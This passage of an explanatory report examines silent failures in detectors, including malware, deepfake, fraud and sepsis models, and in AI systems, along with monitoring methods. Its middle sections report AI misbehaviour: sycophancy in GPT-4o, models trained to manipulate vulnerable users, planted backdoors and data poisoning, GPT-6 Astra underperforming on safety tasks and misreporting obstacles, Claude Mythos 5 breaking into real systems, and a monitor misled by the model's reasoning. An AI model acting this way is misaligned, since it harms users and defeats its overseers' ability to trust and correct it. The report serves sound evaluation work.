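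Detectors that use recorded behaviour can still lose accuracy. In Kamol and colleagues' tests, LightGBM's F1 score with sandbox features alone fell from 85% to 25%. Saul and colleagues found that other learning methods trained on the same sandbox reports also declined. They suggest that Gemini's general knowledge helped it choose behaviours that are suspicious in themselves and ignore coincidences. In one older dataset, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware, so a conventional learner could have treated it as a sign of malware.

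Another problem with the test is that Gemini's training data extend to January 2025 and may have included descriptions of the 2019 and 2020 malware. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. Rules written from 4,307 samples caught 93.9% of another 589, compared with 94.2% in the original test, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the original result. However, they don't say that the 589 samples appeared later than the 4,307, so the result isn't evidence that the rules would keep working over time.

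### Forged images, audio and video

Detectors of forged media must work on forgeries from new generators, the AI systems that make them. Researchers usually train a detector on real media and the output of a few known generators, so it can learn traces that new ones don't leave.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that social media users and visitors to a free checking service had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the items by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they couldn't decide on.

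Open research detectors had AUROCs close to 1 on the collections their developers had used. On the new collection, their average AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Most performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.58. The new collection was harder than ordinary traffic because people mostly submit media they can't judge themselves.

Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven companies and found that the best ones beat the open detectors but were less accurate than trained analysts. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The audio comparison probably favours the commercial detectors a little, because some of the labels depended on products of the same kind. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if people heard signs of forgery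 and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Retraining the open detectors on 60% of the collection improved their results on the rest. This shows they can learn to recognise forgeries from 2024, but the retraining didn't test whether they would recognise those from 2025.

A newer and more controlled test, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), pairs 271 real clips of people speaking with matching fakes made by seven recent video generators. It tested nine open detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On another collection of face swaps and animated faces, which wasn't part of their training, the detectors had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94, so some of what they had learned carried over to other manipulated faces. On the new clips, where the fakes are entirely artificial scenes, their AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, and the detector that had scored 0.94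 fell to 0.50.

That detector's AUROC was 0.35 on fakes from commercial generators, so it usually rated a fake as more genuine than a real clip. Its AUROC on fakes from open generators was 0.57. The comparison isn't exact, since the commercial fakes didn't include official statements.

The available figures for audio come from a company with an interest in the results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors were between 48% and 63% accurate on a test where guessing would be about 50% accurate. One detector labeled every clip fake. Most open audio detectors were trained on a 2019 dataset whose forgeries came from systems built in 2018 or earlier, before criminals could clone a voice from a short sample.

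Users of the detector that called everything fake would soon notice the problem, because it would reject recordings they had made themselves. The failures on video would be harder to notice. The people Shykula and colleagues asked to judge the clips recognised only 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% of those in the older face collection. A newsroom whose staff double-checked the detector's answers would therefore have missed many of its errors. These benchmarks show a large loss of accuracy but not what share of the errors were silent, because they mainly report how well detectors rank or classify media, not how confident the detectors were when wrong.

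### Fraud, where banks keep the results

Many scam texts are meant to end in a bank payment, so fraud detection would be the most natural comparison for the phone company, but it is also the field with the least public evidence. Banks don't publish their detectors' recall on old or new kinds of fraud, partly because the details would help fraudsters, so there is no public measurement of how much recall a working bank's detector loses when fraudsters change their methods.

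Regulators publish fraud losses instead. The *2024 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area at €4.3 billion for 2022. Such a figure could rise because detectors got worse, criminals made more attempts, or people made more payments.

British figures come closer to measuring recall. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while £722 million got through. That would mean they stopped about 67% by value. The calculation leaves out undiscovered fraud, which is the selective-labels problem again. It also leaves out another £451 million that customers lost when criminals persuaded them to make the payments themselves. These payments lack many of the signs of a stolen account because the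 real customer makes them, on the usual phone and with the right password.

The best academic work uses records from payment companies. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million card transactions over three years. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the company learns about other frauds later, when customers dispute a charge. The researchers found that training one model on the investigators' results and another on the delayed reports, then combining them, worked better than training a single model on all the labels. So updating can help in fraud detection too. But their preferred measure was a form of precision, the share of flagged cards that were really fraudulent, which doesn't show how many new kinds of fraud the system missed.

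### Medicine, where nobody is trying to fool the system

Hospitals make a useful comparison because diseases don't change to get past a classifier. Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

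At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts may explain part of the gap from Epic's figures, so the whole gap can't be attributed to a change of hospital.

Staff could see that most alerts were false, but the misses were easy to overlook. When a patient developed sepsis without an alert, doctors diagnosed and treated it as usual, and nobody had to record that the model had missed the case. The hospital had all the information it needed to find these misses, so in Bajaj's terms the blindness was incidental.

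The same model also failed in a way that doctors noticed quickly, because its false alerts interrupted their work. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020, when Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing too many false alerts. This shift was large and did not involve an adversary.

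Epic released an overhauled version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. It also made the model less dependent on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the original model's performance dropped to about chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to respond to a possible infection. Much of its apparent performance had come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected an infection.

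Medical images provide more direct evidence of silent errors. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier for collapsed lungs that had an overall AUROC of 0.87. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. The overall score did not reveal that the AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who still needed a diagnosis.

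In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested whether low confidence could identify such errors. They compared several confidence scores on four kinds of medical image under a range of shifts, and none reliably prevented silent failures. This agrees with Herzog and colleagues' finding for malware, even though nobody had designed the medical images to deceive.

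*Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed models at US veterans' hospitals for nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but increasingly overstated that risk. Adjusting the probabilities can correct this even if the model learns nothing new about the disease.

### What manipulation adds

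The medical cases show that change alone can make a system fail, and that the failure can go unnoticed even when nobody conceals it. Blaming opponents for every loss in the malware and media tests would therefore be wrong. Phone makers update Android, honest developers change how they write apps, and video generators improve mainly because people want better videos.

No study here ran the same detector with and without an adversary, and a fall in F1 for malware can't be compared with a fall in AUROC for sepsis. Joyce and colleagues' collection comes closest to a controlled comparison, because its hardest files came from the same weeks as the ordinary ones but had got past every existing product. Getting past one set of detectors selected for files that were hard for another, just as the scammer in the first section selects texts by resending only those that arrived.

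An adversary can also interfere with the information a detector receives. Saul and colleagues found that the malware their rules missed usually had very short sandbox reports. Some of the programs had crashed, but malware often checks whether it is running in a sandbox and does nothing suspicious if it is. A patient's blood test may also be wrong or missing, but not because of deliberate evasion.

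The types of error may also differ. Covid-19 caused a surge in false sepsis alerts, whereas Haque and colleagues' malware detector raised fewer false alarms as it missed more malware. Ordinary change can increase either type of error, but criminals benefit only from missed cases. Hospitals also usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, and the disease doesn't change in response to an updated model.

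## Can a language model's manipulation pass its developer's tests?

Language models can manipulate people as well as help detect manipulation. Suppose the phone company gives its customers a chatbot that tells them whether a text looks like a scam. Before launch, staff check that it recognises last year's scams, refuses to write new ones and stays polite when customers are rude. Each test exists because somebody foresaw that problem or had seen an earlier chatbot fail that way. If nobody thought to test the chatbot with customers who badly want a prize text to be genuine, it could pass every test and still tell those customers that they have won.

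A test suite covers the problems its developers were already concerned about, much as a training set covers past scams. A good score means that the model rarely does what they looked for on the kinds of prompt they tried, but it is weak evidence about other behavior or other kinds of prompt.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Nobody had intended this behaviour, so it was emergent manipulation.

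OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

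Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and similar problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable measurements. It launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

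The A/B test was less independent than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the update had added to training. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test that counts approval, even if its advice is bad. Testing it on more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

Users soon complained that the model was obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The failure had been silent before launch, but the flattery was so conspicuous that users noticed it within days. A slight increase in the model's tendency to agree would have been much harder for any one user to notice.

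In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, because a sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem. OpenAI said it would add such a test and would block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. It reported a few months later, in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), that its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic.

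### Harmful advice for 2% of users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what can happen when developers train a model on user ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the model towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

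Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use when the simulated users discussed such temptations, and to tell users that a booking they had asked for help with had succeeded when it had failed. It also learned to leave out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and to agree with extreme views when they asked about politics.

All the users in these experiments gave good ratings to such answers, which is unrealistic. So Williams and colleagues repeated the training for the conversations about temptation, with only 2% of users giving those ratings. The model received a short description of each user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or, more often, independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This result didn't depend on the exact wording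 of the descriptions, and it held even when no user was described as gullible.

The phone company's chatbot can illustrate why training would produce such selective behaviour. Suppose customers ask it about scam texts, and 2% of them badly want the texts to be genuine. The invented approval rates are:

| Answer | Most customers (98%) | Hopeful customers (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a scam" | 80% | 20% |
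| "This is genuine" | 10% | 90% |

A chatbot that always warns customers gets an average approval of 78.8%, while one that always reassures them gets 11.6%. One that warns most customers but reassures the hopeful ones gets 80.2%. Training for approval therefore favours lying to the hopeful customers, even though this raises approval by only 1.4 percentage points over always warning.

Williams and colleagues then tested their models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even when every user had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users had done so, the models scored the same as the original model.

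Tests can miss manipulation not only because it is rare, but also because their prompts lack the cues that trigger it. Suppose a model gives harmful advice only to vulnerable users, in 90% of its conversations with them, or 1.8% of all conversations. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have an 84% chance of finding at least one harmful one. But a benchmark whose prompts contain no sign of a vulnerable user would find none, even with a million prompts. Williams and colleagues point out that only the organisation training the model can check its answers on the training conversations, so an outside tester may be unable to reproduce the relevant conditions.

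The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harm very little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, because the filter missed that kind of manipulation.

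The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues also call the simulated feedback in one of the four tasks unrealistic. Their results show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does.

### Does the result hold for other models?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the same settings. Half the users were vulnerable, so the experiments didn't retest the 2% result, but they did measure whether models exploited vulnerable users more than others.

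In the conversations about temptation, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. They exploited users more when asked about trying something harmful for the first time (0.81) or about politics (0.72). This is partly because the model played a therapist in the temptation conversations and received an explicit description of the user's vulnerability. In the other two settings, it had to infer vulnerability from how the user wrote. Larger models seem better at following a cautious role, but also at picking up subtle signs that someone wants approval.

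Eshuijs and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on seven safety benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't predict which models would become exploitative. On questions about trying something harmful, models with safer scores on a sycophancy benchmark exploited users less (a correlation of −0.87), but those scores had no significant correlation with exploitation in the other two settings.

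Testing the models before training did little to predict their later behaviour either. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all showed no extra exploitation of vulnerable users before training in the therapist setting. After training, the 4-billion model exploited them more than the two smallest models in the family did, while the 7- and 14-billion models remained much safer.

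The training method may matter as well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt, which mainly reinforces behaviour that a model already produces fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations from each batch of 160. If 2% of users were vulnerable, about three conversations in a batch would involve them, and a rare harmful answer that pleased one of these users could easily reach the top ten. The 2% result may depend partly on this selection, although Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in preliminary experiments with a second training method.

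Developers have since built tests specifically for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which expands on tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether it changes people's beliefs and decisions. A single score could fail to distinguish a model that manipulates often but ineffectively from one that does so rarely but effectively. These tests fill a gap, but behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user will still appear only if the participants include such users.

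### Hidden triggers

Williams and colleagues compare targeted manipulation to a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Nobody planted the cue in their experiments, but someone who can influence a model's training could plant one.

Ordinary test scores can miss a backdoor. Suppose two chatbots behave identically except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If a share t of test prompts contain the phrase, the chatbots' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ by at most t. If no test prompt contains it, the scores are identical, however badly the second chatbot behaves in response to the phrase. Testers are unlikely to guess the phrase. If it is one of a billion equally likely candidates, a million different guesses have a 0.1% chance of including it.

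Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient tester, by querying it, can find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. For some simple learning methods, inspecting the whole model doesn't reveal the backdoor either. Because the theorem concerns a skilled and dishonest trainer, it matters most to a company that buys a model from somebody else.

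An outsider may need to influence only a tiny part of the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed roughly constant even though the largest models trained on far more ordinary text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that so few documents could plant more complicated behaviour, such as deceiving particular users.

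### Agents that fail without saying so

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a customer's flight. It can stop before the task is done and still send a polite, confident reply. For *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a collection called SILENT-Bench to study such failures. Its agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and their success depends on the final state of the company's database, not on what they tell the customer.

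The main test of failure detection used 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif compared several ways to detect the failures without training on examples of failure:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |
| How far the text differs from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| How far the agent's internal activations differ from successful runs | 0.787 |

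Just counting steps therefore achieved much of what the best method did. But length was an unreliable signal, because failed runs tended to be longer in the airline task and slightly shorter in the retail task. The activation method, a form of OOD detection, worked about equally well in both. After the researchers corrected for transcript length, its AUROC fell to 0.679, which is still above chance (0.5), so it had detected something besides length. The language model used as a judge called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence in that verdict didn't separate failures from successes.

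A simple rule did even better at a different task, naming the step where a run had gone wrong. Always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs where most failures were agents giving up. As with the earthquake question in bot detection, the high scores came mostly from how the researchers built the test. When an agent merely gave up, no earlier action had made the task impossible, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which was usually at the end. They replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that had made the task impossible in only 66 of them. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

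The text-based detector had a similar weakness. In an earlier version of the test, its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customers but fell to 0.547 when a different model did. The activation method scored about the same with both.

Even the best method would produce mostly false alarms in normal use. If 1% of all runs failed and the method flagged 10% of successful runs, 6% of the runs it flagged would be failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first. Their main agent was a small 2024 model that failed about nine times in ten, so the results may not carry over to current agents, which fail less often and perhaps in different ways.

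Current models do misreport their work, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI report that researchers using GPT-6 Astra for safety work noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

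OpenAI then built a test that gave the model matching coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as improving AI capabilities. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model might have treated the safety tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. People using the model noticed the problem before OpenAI built the test.

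Tests have also caught misreporting before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned a planned October release after internal tests found that the model sometimes continued without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a smaller model called Sol. Both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI detected this failure because it tested specifically for omitted obstacles, but a user who relied on the model's report could easily have missed it.

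### A security exercise on the real internet

A model can also fail to respond properly when its own situation changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Their task was to break into a simulated company, and the same actions were harmful when directed at a real one.

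In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. For example, when security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

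Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer a direct question and hadn't seen the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access.

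A second experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued in about 45% of cases either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

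Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed, because many of its models' training environments are simulated. If one environment in 1,000 is real and a model sees evidence 100 times more common in real environments than in simulated ones, the probability that its environment is real is still only about 9%. But the fresh copies had the same training and usually recognised the evidence, so training alone can't explain the model's behaviour. Its earlier actions also seem to have mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

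Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't predicted any of this. None had given the model a task with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the situation was real or simulated. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the only warning was that the second did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found the second version much more useful, so Anthropic released it. As with GPT-4o, people's preference for a model outweighed weak evidence of a problem. The company now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain alignment exercises out of that version's training.

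One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed it. The repeated claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated had misled the monitor, even though Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide what it was doing.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and reported three incidents in July. A fourth had happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

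### How a model differs from a fraudster

A developer's test suite can fail for many of the same reasons as a bot or fraud detector. Both rely on past examples, and both can look successful because the people measuring them never see the missed cases. But a fraudster is separate from the bank's detector and changes methods to make money, while manipulation in a developer's test would come from the model being tested and could occur without anyone intending it.

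Developers can rerun a past situation with one fact changed to see how a model would have acted, which a bank can't do with a fraudster. Anthropic could do this with Mythos 5. Developers can also examine a model's internal activations or run new tests on old models. When Anthropic recreated the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

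These figures are hard to interpret, however, because whenever the models acted harmfully, their reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model that responds to signs of a test may behave better or worse in real use. It may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, whereas malware that stays inactive in a sandbox is usually designed to do so. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere.

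The right answer is also harder to define for a chatbot. A bank can usually find out eventually whether a customer authorised a payment. But when a chatbot encourages someone to leave a job, whether the encouragement was kind or manipulative may depend on facts about that person's life that no tester knows, and the person may be grateful either way.

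## What brings silent failures to light sooner?

The easiest way to look for silent failures is to have software monitor the incoming data, since it can check every message without anyone labelling it. Having people read messages or try to fool the detector takes more work, but can expose failures that leave no trace in the data.

### Comparing new data with old

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on images that they had altered in various ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most images of one class. The test that worked best overall reuses a classifier that the company already has:

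1. Run the classifier on held-out old inputs and on new inputs, and record the probability it gives to each class.
2. For each class, find the share of old inputs and the share of new inputs that score below each possible value. Take the largest gap between the two shares.
3. Convert the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance.
4. If there are K classes, raise an alarm when the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. Dividing by K keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

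With 1,000 new images, this test detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

A new scam usually affects far fewer messages than that. If it makes up 1% of texts and nothing else changes, it can move the share of texts below any score by at most one percentage point. With 10,000 old texts and 10,000 new ones, the gap has to exceed about 1.9 points to trigger an alarm, so the test will probably miss the scam. With 10 million of each, a gap of 0.06 points is enough. Even then, the test will miss the new scams if the detector gives them the same range of scores as ordinary texts.

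A test that can detect a change of 0.06 points will also react to holidays, elections and television votes. Rabanser and colleagues saw alarms over harmless changes in their experiments. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is divided into training and test images that researchers usually treat as random draws from the same source. The test raised an alarm because the sixes in one part slanted slightly more than those in the other, which made no difference to the classifier. In another experiment, the old data showed objects from one side and the new data from the other. The test correctly detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

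Harmless alarms take up investigators' time. A company that gets an alarm every day will also learn to ignore them, including any about real scams.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The phone company trains a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones, then has people label the texts it most confidently classifies as new. If the original detector gets many of these wrong, the change is harmful. In the experiments, this meant labelling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the new images. The second classifier also learns from the texts themselves, so it can pick up a new phrase that the scam detector ignores. However, it needs plenty of data and did badly with 100 images or fewer.

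Rabanser and colleagues don't offer their tests as a defence against attackers. Reducing a message to a few scores discards information, and they argue that accidental changes are unlikely to hide entirely in the discarded part. But a scammer who keeps rewriting a text until the detector scores it as ordinary is looking for a change that does hide there.

### Monitoring disagreement without labels

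A monitor would raise fewer alarms about harmless changes if it reacted only to changes that might make the detector wrong. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to do this with D3M, a method that measures disagreement between models that fit the old data.

A simple version is to count the new texts on which two equally accurate formulas disagree, as the company did earlier with the formulas based on links and new accounts.

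D3M does this with a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of just one. The deployed model uses the average. To set up the monitor, the company draws a batch of familiar inputs and samples many sets of predictions from the plausible range. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model, then repeats this with many other batches. Once the system is in use, the company calculates the same rate for each batch of new inputs. If it accepts a 10% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when the new disagreement rate is higher than 90% of the recorded ones.

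Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy: a move between hospitals for a model that predicts heart disease, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tumour slides from a different hospital. The table shows how often three methods detected the change from 50 new inputs.

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
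| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron did better on two of the three, but it requires keeping the original training data and training further models while the system is in use. D3M requires neither, which matters to a hospital that can't store old patient records indefinitely. But its results were less stable. On the heart data, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repeated runs.

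The researchers also tested a change that should not cause an alarm. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later records. Its accuracy barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, though some other methods did so more often. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, accuracy fell sharply and D3M detected the drop.

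Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches every model with a low enough error on the old data. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on new data than on old, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. A harmless alarm can still occur when the deployed model is right about the new inputs but another model that fits the old data is wrong about them, because the two then disagree.

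Detection works only if the highest rate at which any alternative model disagrees with the deployed model is greater on new data than on old. Otherwise the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how many inputs the company collects. This can happen when the deployed model was poorly trained, because the alternatives already disagree with it often on familiar data.

The theory also assumes that the correct answer for a given input hasn't changed. An assumption like this is unavoidable, since no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. When scammers took over the courier's old text about customs fees, the messages stayed the same, so the disagreement between models would too. D3M would also miss the hijacked account's text about an urgent bill if every plausible model classified it as harmless, as the formulas based on links and new accounts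 do.

### Adding a few labels

A small number of labels removes the need to assume what kind of shift has occurred. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines these labels with many more that come from a second model, such as a language model, and may be wrong.

Suppose a language model judges 10,000 of this week's texts, and staff label another 500 chosen at random. The language model judges those 500 too. In its simplest form, the estimate is

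error rate = A + B − C

where

- A is the share of the 10,000 texts on which the detector and the language model disagree, say 6%
- B is the share of the 500 texts on which the detector is wrong according to staff, say 8%
- C is the share of the 500 texts on which the detector and the language model disagree, say 5%

The estimated error rate is 6% + 8% − 5% = 9%. Because staff chose the 500 texts at random, A and C cancel out on average, and B equals the true error rate on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the language model is very inaccurate. A good language model makes the estimate less variable. If the 500 texts happen to include unusually many hard ones, B and C will both be too high, and subtracting C removes some of the excess.

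The monitor keeps a running average of these estimates and calculates a lower bound on the true average error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, which would otherwise make false alarms more likely. If the true average never rises above the original rate by more than this tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most a limit that the company chooses. Zhang and colleagues used a quite lenient limit of 25% in most of their experiments. The guarantee holds however the data shift, but only if the labels are correct and the labelled items are a random sample of current traffic.

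In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The classifier's error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor, which used both kinds of image, raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began receiving questions that it couldn't answer, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The new monitor improves modestly on using the labels alone, and most of the benefit comes from having some labels at all.

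The running average can also delay the alarm. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 5% for 300 days, and then a new scam raises it to 15%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the true running average doesn't pass 7% until 75 days after the scam begins. If the company had restarted the average 30 days before the scam, it would pass 7% in about a week, but every restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

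A rare scam hardly changes the overall error rate. If it makes up 0.1% of traffic and always gets through, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to that rate, which is within any sensible tolerance. To catch it, the company has to look specifically at the messages the detector passed.

### Reading what the detector passed

In a random audit, staff read a random sample of the texts that the detector let through. Suppose a share p of those texts are scams. The chance that a sample of n texts contains none is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to be no more than 5%, so

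n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

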